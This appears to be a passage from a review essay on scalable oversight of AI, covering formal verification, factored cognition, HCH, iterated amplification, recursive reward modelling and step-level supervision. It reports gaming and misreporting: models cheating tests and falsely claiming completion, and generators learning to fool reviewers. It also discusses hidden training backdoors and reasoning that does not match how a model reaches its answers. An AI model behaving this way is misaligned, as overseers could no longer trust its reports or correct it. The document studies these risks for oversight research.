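Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that works this way. A person or model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. Leike gives a theorem prover paired with a proof checker as an example of an AI system that could be safe and clearly useful to alignment research, since people could rely on its proofs without trusting the system that wrote them.

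Someone still has to choose $S$. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting function $f$ and states the requirement as "for every list $x$, $f(x)$ is in ascending order". A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The developer also needed to require that $f(x)$ contain exactly the items in $x$. A theorem written in a formal language may also mean something different from what a mathematician reading it would assume. In Lean, for example, $3 - 5$ equals 0 if both numbers are natural numbers. And a valid proof is worthless if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

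Wentworth thinks this problem is severe for ordinary software. If he outsourced a large block of an app's code, stating what he wanted in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, assuming he understood what he wanted well enough to state it. He also imagines an AI system that gives him a proof that a particular refrigerator best serves his long-term values. He could check the logic, but he doesn't know his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

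The hospital's engineer is in a better position than Wentworth, because the old system can serve as the specification. The statement to prove is that the new code gives the same result as the old code for every input. The engineer still has to judge what counts as an input. A statement that covers one booking at a time leaves out what happens when two receptionists book the same slot at once. More generally, *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that explicitly written software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that developers will have to deal with the remaining risks another way.

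Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, without a formal proof. A judge can either follow the argument by hand or have someone translate it into Lean, whose kernel checks only the translation. Following it by hand is risky with current models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors that frontier models already make.

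Developers usually settle for tests, which specify a program's behaviour only on selected inputs and can reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones. For example, a test that requires one exact error message will reject a correct program that words the message differently. A program can also pass by exploiting the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 figures from coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Experimenters can count such cases reliably because they know in advance that any apparent success is false. On an ordinary task, developers can't assume this, because a program that passes may be correct.

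### Is alignment research easy to judge?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, doubts that people could judge alignment proposals from AI systems. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that humans couldn't verify the decisive contributions he thinks AI systems would have to make, possibly including alignment research. Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", mainly because it conflicts with experience in other kinds of research and development.

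That experience may not carry over. Christiano himself writes that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. But he expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures won't force anyone to solve it until it is too late. He thinks researchers will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. He still expects experiments to teach them a lot, though they will have to decide for themselves which experiments resemble the real problem.

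Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find a solution independently. Human research would then be in trouble too. This is a good reason to hope that alignment research is easier to evaluate, but only weak evidence that it is. In the same essay, Leike says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

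Human researchers also have evidence about each other that they lack about AI systems. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by considering the authors' reputations and the peer review it went through. Most real evaluation combines the two. A manager may read code well enough to catch honest mistakes but not deliberate sabotage, which is sufficient if the manager has good grounds for thinking the programmer is honest. Without such grounds, the same review supports a much weaker conclusion.

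Carlsmith also separates kinds of research by how people evaluate them. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Much other research resembles ordinary science, where researchers interpret experiments, test new predictions or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods can settle the questions in time, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and forecasting the long-term future, where experts have a poor record of reaching agreement. Alignment research includes all three kinds. For example, measuring whether a model hides its reasoning is ordinary science, but deciding whether an untested plan for controlling future systems would work is conceptual.

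Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved*, written at Anthropic, supports this division. Several areas of alignment research now have usable measures, including weak-to-strong generalisation and safeguards tested with automated attacks. Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on what Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress. Leike says they don't know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve.

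Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute define a related category of tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that even the measurable parts of alignment research depend on such tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of smaller models. The test score may be exact, but someone has to judge what it implies about the system in real use. Ten papers might each report correctly that a new model looks safe, yet all depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. A developer who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident that the model is safe.

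Leike thinks developers can work around much of this. They could have models try many research ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times. They could also write a rubric, train against it, and refine it until it became hard to exploit. In Leike's experience, decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small part of researchers' time. Jacob Pfau, in a reply copied into the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, objects that such judgement is needed throughout the work. A model that writes an experiment's code also decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, and nobody can double-check every choice. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Pfau, give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. A human reviewer could easily overlook this, because a human researcher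 would be unlikely to do it. Replication might not help, since repeating the experiment with the same file would probably reproduce the misleading result.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Automated researchers could, for instance, plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which forms of assistance help people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that researchers could build an AI system as good as top human experts at alignment research without major conceptual advances that they could not test. But he accepts that the final safety case for such a system, the argument that it is safe enough to use, would be partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a safety assessment can be catastrophically flawed even if every piece of research behind it is correct. The disagreement is therefore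 mostly about how much conceptual judgement developers need before they have trustworthy help with it.

### When the generator is more capable than the judge

Carlsmith uses a police interview to illustrate the problem of a more capable generator. A detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and an ordinary person would struggle to invent a story like that. A superintelligent suspect could invent one easily, so the same alibi is good evidence only when it comes from an ordinary person.

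Training makes this worse. A commenter on *\[Link\] A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier essay by Leike, argued that rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer automatically rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Another commenter thought it very unclear how big a problem this would be for alignment research. The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that the first commenter's mechanism is real. Bowkis and colleagues expect that the same pressure will concentrate a research agent's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In Song and colleagues' tests, the gap also shrank as the generator became more capable, even though it had not been trained to deceive the verifier.

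Leike accepts that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious system could plant a hidden behaviour in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the training code. Reviewers may also be unable to run suspicious code before approving it. Leike concedes that it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw, which would reverse the gap between evaluating and generating.

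The main reply is that nobody has to judge a superintelligence directly. Carlsmith and Leike are both interested in an automated researcher about as good as the best humans. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment researchers will be able to understand such a system's work, since it falls within their own expertise. Carlsmith makes a similar point about string theory. He says a giant team of untrained online workers would probably fail to evaluate a new result even with AI help. Expert physicists might also fail to evaluate superhuman string theory, but they should find it substantially easier to evaluate work at the level of the best human physicists.

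This reply covers only the first automated researcher, whose job is to help align a more capable successor. A contributor to the discussion of *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* suggests using today's models, which they consider pretty smart and very aligned, to monitor the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same process as a series of handovers in which each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. Any mistaken approval can undermine the ones that follow. If each handover had an independent 5% chance of a mistaken approval, ten in a row would all go right only about 60% of the time. Errors shared across generations could make later checks nearly worthless, while small steps between generations might make each check easier. Nobody has good estimates of the error rate or the size of either effect.

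### Using work that nobody could have produced

Leike's basic rule is to discard anything that people can't rigorously evaluate. If a model writes code that relies on an unexplained intuition, an assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the overseer rejects the code. The overseer doesn't need to know whether the intuition was right or the model was trying to slip in a bug. This keeps the procedure sound but incomplete, because some of the rejected work will have been correct. People must then use something less efficient or do the task themselves. Leike thinks this limitation is easier to accept in alignment research than in a commercial product, since an automated researcher doesn't have to compete in a market.

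Some errors will still get through, and how much they matter depends on what the judge's verdict is used for. The commenter who defended delegation under Wentworth's post argued that a meaningful probability of catching fraud is enough, and in training it can be. Suppose honest work gets an average reward of 0.5, while cheating gets 1 if the judge misses it and −1 if the judge catches it. With a 30% detection rate, cheating gets $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average, which is less than honest work gets. With a 20% rate it gets 0.6, and training favours cheating. Even the 30% rate protects training only if it holds for every kind of cheating the model can find. The same rate is inadequate for checking a finished system before release, because most of the cheating would pass.

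The hardest cases are those where the evidence arrives too late. Leike describes a model that is excellent at predicting how drugs affect the body but can't explain its predictions. Human trials could test a drug it designed, but they would not reveal side effects that take many years to appear. Assisted humans would then be no better at evaluating drugs than the model is at designing them. Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling, the method his essay defends, would work poorly here unless developers had enough safety margin to train on real outcomes.

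Advice has the same problem. A company can eventually see whether a business strategy made money, but Carlsmith notes that training on such delayed results takes a long time and yields few examples. It may also be hard to tell what caused a result. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people on a project do their part correctly. When it fails, the person who built one component can't tell, even in hindsight, whether that component caused the failure. An overseer who followed a hundred pieces of a model's advice over ten years could be just as unsure which of them to penalise.

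## What makes a task decomposable

An overseer who cannot judge a piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge it in parts. Decomposition arranges those parts as a tree, with the original question at the root. How far this extends oversight depends on how many hard tasks can be broken into a usable tree.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

*Factored Cognition*, a project of the non-profit Ought, starts from the questions that a person with a computer can answer in 15 minutes. The person can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose the person can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who get 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought. Although each person still thinks for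 at most 15 minutes, one further level brings the total to over 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people who each see a small part of a problem can together solve any task that one person could solve given long thought. This is a strong claim because someone who studies physics for a year can build on what they learned earlier, while each person working on a part knows only what others wrote down for them. Ought leaves open which tasks, if any, could not be solved this way.

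Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, takes the idea to its limit. He imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". If $H(q, M)$ is Hugh's answer to question $q$ when he can use machine $M$, the definition is

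$$\text{HCH}(q) = H(q, \text{HCH})$$

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment". He didn't know whether systems built to approximate HCH would be as capable as the models inside them. He also expected that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it objected that many machines probably satisfy the definition, including some weird ones. For example, if Hugh passes every question to the machine and repeats its answer, any machine satisfies the definition, even one that always answers "no". Limiting the depth removes the ambiguity. Let $\text{HCH}_0$ be Hugh alone and $\text{HCH}_{n+1}$ be Hugh consulting $\text{HCH}_n$. Each level is then uniquely defined, though a Hugh who only passes questions on gains nothing from the extra levels.

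### Splitting a task to do it or to judge it

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, discuss how to choose between two designs for a city's public transport. Waiting to see which design works better could take ten years. They instead split the comparison into usefulness, cost and possible risks. Cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption, and someone can eventually answer a question about construction by looking up what similar projects cost. A person then weighs the results, which requires value judgements such as how to trade immediate costs against distant ones.

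Designing a good transit network is harder to split up than evaluating one. The best route for one line depends on where the others run, so ten people who each plan a line without seeing the rest may produce a poor network even if each line is sensible. Once a design is finished, all the routes are fixed, so the people estimating its cost can work largely separately from those forecasting passenger numbers. Evaluating a solution can therefore be easier to decompose than generating one.

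Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument one step at a time. The arguments supported true or false claims about film reviews, and each participant saw one step without the review or the other steps. Verdicts on the main claims were no better than chance when there were no supporting steps to examine, but improved across a range of settings with one or two levels of argument, because participants could spot implausible steps in arguments for false claims. The arguments were short and Ought describes its analysis as exploratory, so the experiment is evidence that this approach can work, but not that it works for long or technical arguments.

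### What a leaf needs to see

Some subtasks need only local context. A person adding 7 and 8 as part of a long multiplication doesn't need to know what the sum is for. Larger questions can sometimes be broken into questions this small. Christiano and colleagues give the example of finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The answer depends on the whole document, but an overseer might ask about smaller and smaller parts of it until each question concerns an isolated fact. A question can also come with a reference to a text instead of the text itself. "Why did the driver crash the car?" could include a link to a novel, and whoever answers it would open only the pages they need.

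Splitting a task into subquestions works if the person asking them knows roughly what to ask for. In a meeting, someone who tried an idea last week will interrupt when a colleague suggests it again. Isolated workers in a tree can't interrupt, so the others hear the warning only if somebody asks for it. An engineer sceptical of factored cognition gives a similar example from hardware projects. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the algorithm, or to realise that the team misunderstood the customer's requirements. People with an overlapping understanding of the project can notice this, but a specialist who receives only the question about the laser probably can't.

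### When a split settles the question

Suppose an overseer splits a statement $s$ into the parts $s_1$ to $s_n$. True parts establish the whole only if

$$(s_1 \land s_2 \land \dots \land s_n) \Rightarrow s$$

Splitting a task into subtasks assumes that the subtasks cover everything that matters, and someone has to check that assumption. Suppose an overseer judges one of two transport designs better because it is cheaper and faster. That conclusion can be wrong even if every estimate of cost and speed is right, because nobody asked whether wheelchair users could reach the platforms.

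The subquestions that are not split further must also be within the overseer's ability, so splitting has to make the questions easier. Splitting "Is this network secure?" does not make it easier if one of the subquestions is "Has anyone overlooked anything?", which is about as hard as the original question.

Someone must then be able to combine the answers reliably. If one design costs £200 million less but adds four minutes to the average journey, correct answers about cost and journey time don't settle which design to choose. Finally, small errors in the answers to the smallest subquestions must not accumulate into a wrong final answer.

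In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran, the split, the leaves and the rule for combining answers were all sound by construction. In one task, a model had to work out where an item $x$ ends up after $k$ repetitions of a shuffle $\sigma$. A hard-coded rule halved the number of repetitions at each level:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big)$$

Odd numbers required one extra single shuffle, and the tree ended in single shuffles, which the procedure could look up. Even in this task, deeper questions were slightly harder to answer correctly, because each answer depended on several correct answers from the level below. Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

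### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 leaves to be right, and each is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Now let three voters answer each leaf, with the majority deciding. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.001^2 \times 0.999 + 0.001^3 \approx 0.000003$$

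Tripling the work raises the chance that all 1,000 leaves are right from about 37% to about 99.7%.

Shared errors reduce this gain, as they do when several judges check the same answer. The table assumes that all three voters make a fraction of their errors together and the rest independently.

| Share of each voter's errors common to all three | Chance that all 1,000 leaves are right |
|---|---|
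| 0% | 99.7% |
| 21% | 81% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 100% | 37% |

The 21% row matches the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of different judges. The errors of copies of a single model may well be more correlated. A correlation of 50% removes most of the gain from voting.

Errors accumulate differently when the overseer is judging an answer. Suppose one voter checks each leaf, and the judge rejects the answer if any leaf looks wrong. The judge accepts an answer with a single false leaf only if the check on that leaf fails, which happens 0.1% of the time regardless of the tree's size. But a correct answer has 1,000 chances to trigger a false alarm, so the judge will reject it 63% of the time. The procedure is sound but far from complete until someone rechecks the alarms.

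This favourable soundness figure holds only if the judge checks every leaf, since a random sample of ten would miss a single false leaf 99% of the time. It also fails if the generator has learned which leaves the judge gets wrong, or if the argument contains a flaw that nobody can feasibly find.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied extreme decomposition to the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $D$ disks takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

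Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. The call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. If a vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

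$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. With $p = 0.999$ and 20 disks, one vote per step would almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of two votes would succeed about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

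Small steps make voting affordable, because votes help only when they match. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each move right 99% of the time, two calls would rarely return the same correct sequence. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the run would cost about 23,000 times as much as one with a single move per call and the same required lead in votes.

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The system discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER completed every move correctly.

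The errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. This happened on many more steps when Meyerson and colleagues counted long responses as votes and repaired bad formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed some of the correlation, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

A few such steps can ruin a long task, because voting helps only where the right answer is the most common one. Suppose that at one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needed a lead of three votes to win, the right answer would win 23% of the time, and if it needed a lead of ten, the right answer would win less than 2% of the time.

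The Tower of Hanoi is close to an ideal task for decomposition. The prompt supplied the strategy, so no model had to find the decomposition. Each step needed only a few numbers as context and had one correct answer, so the system could compare votes exactly. The steps were also similar in difficulty. Because Meyerson and colleagues knew the right answers, they could measure error rates on 10,000 random steps before choosing a model and setting the lead an answer needed to win the vote. An overseer with a real task would lack most of these advantages.

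A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues were testing whether models can carry out a known plan over many steps. They leave the insight needed to make the plan mostly to future work, though they report promising early trials on multiplying large numbers, in which models also proposed how to split the problem. The main result shows that errors need not accumulate when a good tree is available, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can find such a tree for harder work.

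### Chess, dominoes and combined harms

A strong chess player can often see that White is better without being able to explain fully why. A tree of beginners trying to reach the same verdict could split it into questions about the safety of each king, the pawns and the activity of the pieces. But how much an exposed king matters depends on the rest of the board, so combining the answers takes the intuition the beginners lack.

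The rules of chess give an exact way to decompose the question of whether White is winning. With White to move, White is winning if some move keeps White winning against every reply. The leaves of the resulting tree are finished games, which beginners can judge. However, with about 30 legal moves per turn, looking ahead ten moves by each side gives $30^{20}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$, lines of play. Some supporters of factored cognition accept impossibly large trees in theory because they intend to train a model to approximate the answers without running the whole tree. The overseer then has to trust the approximation on questions where nobody has run the tree.

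A theorem that needs a new concept is difficult for another reason. Suppose we remove two opposite corners from an 8-by-8 grid and try to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. A tree that splits the problem by where each domino goes soon has a vast number of cases. But if we colour the squares alternately black and white, every domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain, and the dominoes can't cover them all.

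A beginner can check each step of that proof, so it decomposes well for a judge. Finding the proof is harder, because no obvious subquestion leads to the idea of colouring the squares. Supporters of factored cognition recognise a harder version of this problem, in which people with 15 minutes each work on an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader would have spent weeks learning the necessary concepts. One suggestion is to devote part of the tree to deciding which approach to take, but nobody has shown that this would reliably produce new concepts.

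Harm can also come from combining parts that are harmless separately. Suppose the hospital publishes a file of diagnoses with dates of birth and postcodes but no names, and a local club publishes its members' names, dates of birth and postcodes. A reviewer who sees only one file will find no diagnosis attached to a name, but anyone with both files can work out which members have which illness. Reviewers could compare files in pairs, but 1,000 files make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. It would be better to ask what an outsider would need to identify a patient and search the files for each item, but the overseer can do this only after thinking of the harm.

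Meyerson and colleagues suggest that narrow subtasks would make AI systems safer, because developers could restrict and audit each model more easily and models would find it harder to collude. That is plausible for a model that might misbehave by itself. But the same restriction would stop an honest model from noticing harm that its work causes when combined with other models' work.

### Is HCH an infinite bureaucracy?

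Critics compare HCH to a bureaucracy with infinitely many employees. In their experience, companies are bad at dividing intellectual work even though most employees honestly try to help. Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic because organisations often far outperform individuals. They also expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people. The copies have no conflicting interests and can work one after another on tasks that are difficult to do in parallel. The collaboration doesn't need to be efficient, since a model can still learn from the result if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. Other supporters add that once developers find a good way to divide tasks, they could reuse it in every copy.

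Shared goals may not prevent every coordination problem. One critic reports that start-ups of about 20 people who mostly want the same thing still have plenty of them. A colleague who wants to help may not know how valuable a request is to the person making it, who in turn may not know how much work it will cause. Supporters reply that an idealised tree has unlimited labour for finding such things out. A real system would not, so the work of communicating remains a serious objection to any practical version.

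Ought tested this with a relay experiment on programming puzzles, in which each participant worked for a few minutes and passed on their notes. According to a second-hand account from one participant, people spent most of their turns catching up and often repeated earlier work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Before the experiment, one supporter of factored cognition had predicted that solving a harder puzzle with ten minutes per person would be nearly impossible. The relay also passed one document down a line instead of sending separate questions to separate people. The result is good evidence that people struggle to improvise a division of labour in very short turns, but weaker evidence about a large tree of subtasks with well-practised methods.

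Another objection is that persuasive messages can spread through the tree whether or not they are true. Someone deep in the tree might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If each reader finds the message convincing and passes it on, it can reach the root even though everyone is honest. If one person in a million writes such a message, a four-level tree of 1,010,101 people has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Careful participants could watch for these messages, and experiments on the subquestions could expose false ones. The critic who raised this problem thinks very careful people might cope but is more pessimistic about almost everyone else.

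People working in a tree of subquestions can carry out any algorithm if they follow simple instructions and pass on the results. It is less certain whether they can find the right algorithm through short, separate pieces of work. Critics argue that a plan to solve alignment this way could fail if people can't split even one essential subproblem. Christiano and colleagues set a lower bar for training, where subanswers are useful if they help at all. An overseer who must certify finished work needs more, because a partial tree may leave out the question that would have exposed a fault.

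## Methods that supervise through subtasks

Running a large tree of subquestions for every decision would take far too much effort, so several methods use small trees, either to train a model or to check one piece of work. Christiano and colleagues designed one of them, iterated amplification, for tasks they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can demonstrate or directly judge ideal work on these tasks, and the long-run results take years to appear.

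### Iterated amplification

The method starts with a person, $H$, and an untrained model, $X$. Amplification means letting $H$ call on $X$ many times while answering a question, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ stands for the two working together. Training has four parts:

1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ and asks a subquestion $Q_1$, to which $X$ returns an answer $A_1$. After $k$ subquestions, $H$ writes a final answer $A$. The system stores the whole exchange, $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
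2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to predict $H$'s decisions: which subquestion $H$ asks next, and what $H$ concludes from the answers.
3. $H'$ takes over $H$'s role and works with $X$ to answer many more questions.
4. $X$ learns to give the resulting answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

All four processes run at the same time. Because $X$'s answers change as it improves, $H'$ must keep training on new decisions from $H$ to stay accurate.

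At first $X$'s answers are useless, so $H$ can answer only the questions that need no help. $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then rely on $X$ for easy subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ then learns to answer too. Each round adds only one level of splitting, but $X$'s direct answers already reflect the earlier levels. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of $H$, much like the tree in HCH.

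The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way. A search improved on the model's first guess at a move, and the model then learned to predict the search's result. The rules of the game determined who had won, but iterated amplification has no such external score. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how $H$ splits questions and combines the answers. If $H$ omits a consideration when splitting a question, such as wheelchair access in the earlier transport example, $X$ learns to omit it too.

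Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks, using a short program as $H$. One was the repeated shuffle described earlier. In the others, $X$ had to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs matching a pattern, find which labelled point a given point was connected to, and find the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The program could look up basic facts, such as whether two points were linked, but nobody gave $X$ the correct answers to the questions it was learning to answer.

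The route task shows how $X$ could improve without them. To choose the first step from one point to another, the program took one suggestion from $X$ and a second from either $X$ or a random choice of neighbour. It kept whichever one $X$ estimated to be closer to the destination. $X$'s distance estimates were random at first, but the program could confirm directly that two linked points were one step apart, and correct estimates could then spread to points farther apart.

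$X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split up the questions. Amplification roughly doubled the computation per question. These 2018 experiments used small models trained from scratch on puzzles with known decompositions. They show that training can be stable without an external score, but Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples of decomposition.

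### When the model copies its own mistakes

$X$ learns from answers that it helped to produce, so it can learn its own mistakes. Take the shuffle task, and suppose that each time $X$ learns a new level, imitation introduces fresh errors into 1% of its answers. The program looks up single shuffles, so $X$ is right 99% of the time about two repetitions. Four repetitions require two of those answers and another round of imitation, which gives $0.99^3$, or 97%. For 32 repetitions the figure is

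$$0.99^{31} \approx 0.73$$

With new errors in only 0.1% of answers, it would be 97%. The loss at each level in the actual experiments was small, but real questions may have many more levels, and imitating a person's messy decisions is likely to be less accurate.

A later round can correct a mistake only if something exposes it. The program in the experiments returned a question mark when $X$'s answers contradicted each other or did not determine a result. A wrong answer consistent with everything else would go undetected, and it would look the same as a correct one in the training data. $H'$ can also introduce its own mistakes, for example by leaving out a subquestion that $H$ asks only occasionally.

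Developers also have to train $X$ on every kind of subquestion that might come up. If $H$ asks about flood risk but $X$ was trained only on questions about cost and passenger numbers, its answers will be poor even if $H$ split the original question well. In the experiments, the original questions covered all the subquestions. For realistic tasks, Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to ensure this coverage.

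Once trained, $X$ answers in one go and may use a completely different method from the one $H$ used. Running $X$ takes little compute, and some problems are easier to solve as a whole than in pieces. But when $X$ gives a surprising answer, the overseer has no subquestions to inspect.

### Recursive reward modelling

Imitation also limits $X$ to answers that $H$ and the copies of $X$ could have written together. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, the helpers instead assist the overseer in evaluating an answer, and the overseer's rating becomes the generator's reward. The generator can then find answers that the overseer and the helpers would never have produced, as long as the overseer and the helpers can recognise those answers as good.

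The hospital's engineer, for example, might want to train a model to rewrite appointment systems. The engineer can't rate a 60,000-line change unaided, but could first train narrower assistants. One might list every place where a program handles dates, and another might run the same bookings through two systems and report the differences. The engineer can judge this work directly on small programs, so ordinary RLHF is enough to train the assistants. The engineer then uses their reports to rate whole changes and trains the generator on those ratings, also with RLHF. The finished generator could then serve as an assistant for evaluating a harder task.

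If $A_n$ is the model trained at stage $n$, the pattern is

$$H \text{ rates } A_1, \qquad H \text{ with help from } A_n \text{ rates } A_{n+1}$$

The method requires evaluation to be easier than generation at every stage, and the work of evaluating to split into tasks that the earlier models can do. It is close to amplification. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the judgements of $H$ and the copies of $X$.

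The assistants may not be trustworthy. For example, if the assistant that compares bookings fails to report differences on the night the clocks go back, the engineer gives a broken change a high rating, and training makes such changes more common. If the generator trained on that rating later becomes an assistant, the fault can affect the next stage. The assistants also learned from the engineer's ratings, so they may have learned to write reports that the engineer finds convincing.

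The engineer can spot-check the assistants, but the generator may learn to produce the kind of change they fail on. An advantage of critics, the assistants that search for flaws, is that the engineer can often check what they report.

### Rewarding each step

Process supervision gives feedback on the steps of a piece of work instead of only on its result. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. Rewarding correct answers would reinforce the method, while rewarding correct steps would penalise it.

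Lightman and colleagues (2023) used this approach in mathematics. People labelled the individual steps of a model's solutions, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. If it gives step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being correct, the score for the whole solution is

$$\prod_i p_i$$

If nine steps of a solution score 0.98 and one scores 0.3, multiplying them gives the solution a score of about 0.25, and the overseer can see from the 0.3 which step to check. An ordinary reward model could give the solution the same score without indicating which step was at fault.

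In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) give two reasons to expect supervising the steps of a task to matter more as tasks get harder. Nobody can score a forecast about the distant future when a model makes it, so people have to judge the evidence and assumptions behind it. If they reward the forecast alone, they may get forecasts that look systematic but are worse in ways nobody can measure. Feedback on results also invites reward hacking. Reviewing earlier work on arithmetic word problems, they report that step-by-step feedback made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret, but needed more human labels than feedback on answers.

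The method assumes that the labeller can judge every step and that the steps a model writes down are the ones that lead to its answer.

### Whether the written steps matter

A model can write out sensible reasoning and still choose its answer for another reason, such as a hint from the user. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes this less likely. They used an early Anthropic model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets and compared three ways of reasoning. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before answering. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers subquestions in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers the subquestions in separate calls that don't include the original question.

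One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. If a user adds "I think the answer is yes", a model that reasons in one continuous text has the hint in its context throughout. In factored decomposition, the hint can't influence a call that receives only "How many members did LostAlone have?"

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
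|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity of the final answer to mistakes inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading cue | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

If a model uses its written reasoning, inserting a mistake into that reasoning should often change its answer. Writing the reasoning as subquestions accounted for most of the improvement on this measure, but only the method with separate calls reduced the effect of misleading cues. Even then, the cues could still sway the model in the last call, which included the original question again.

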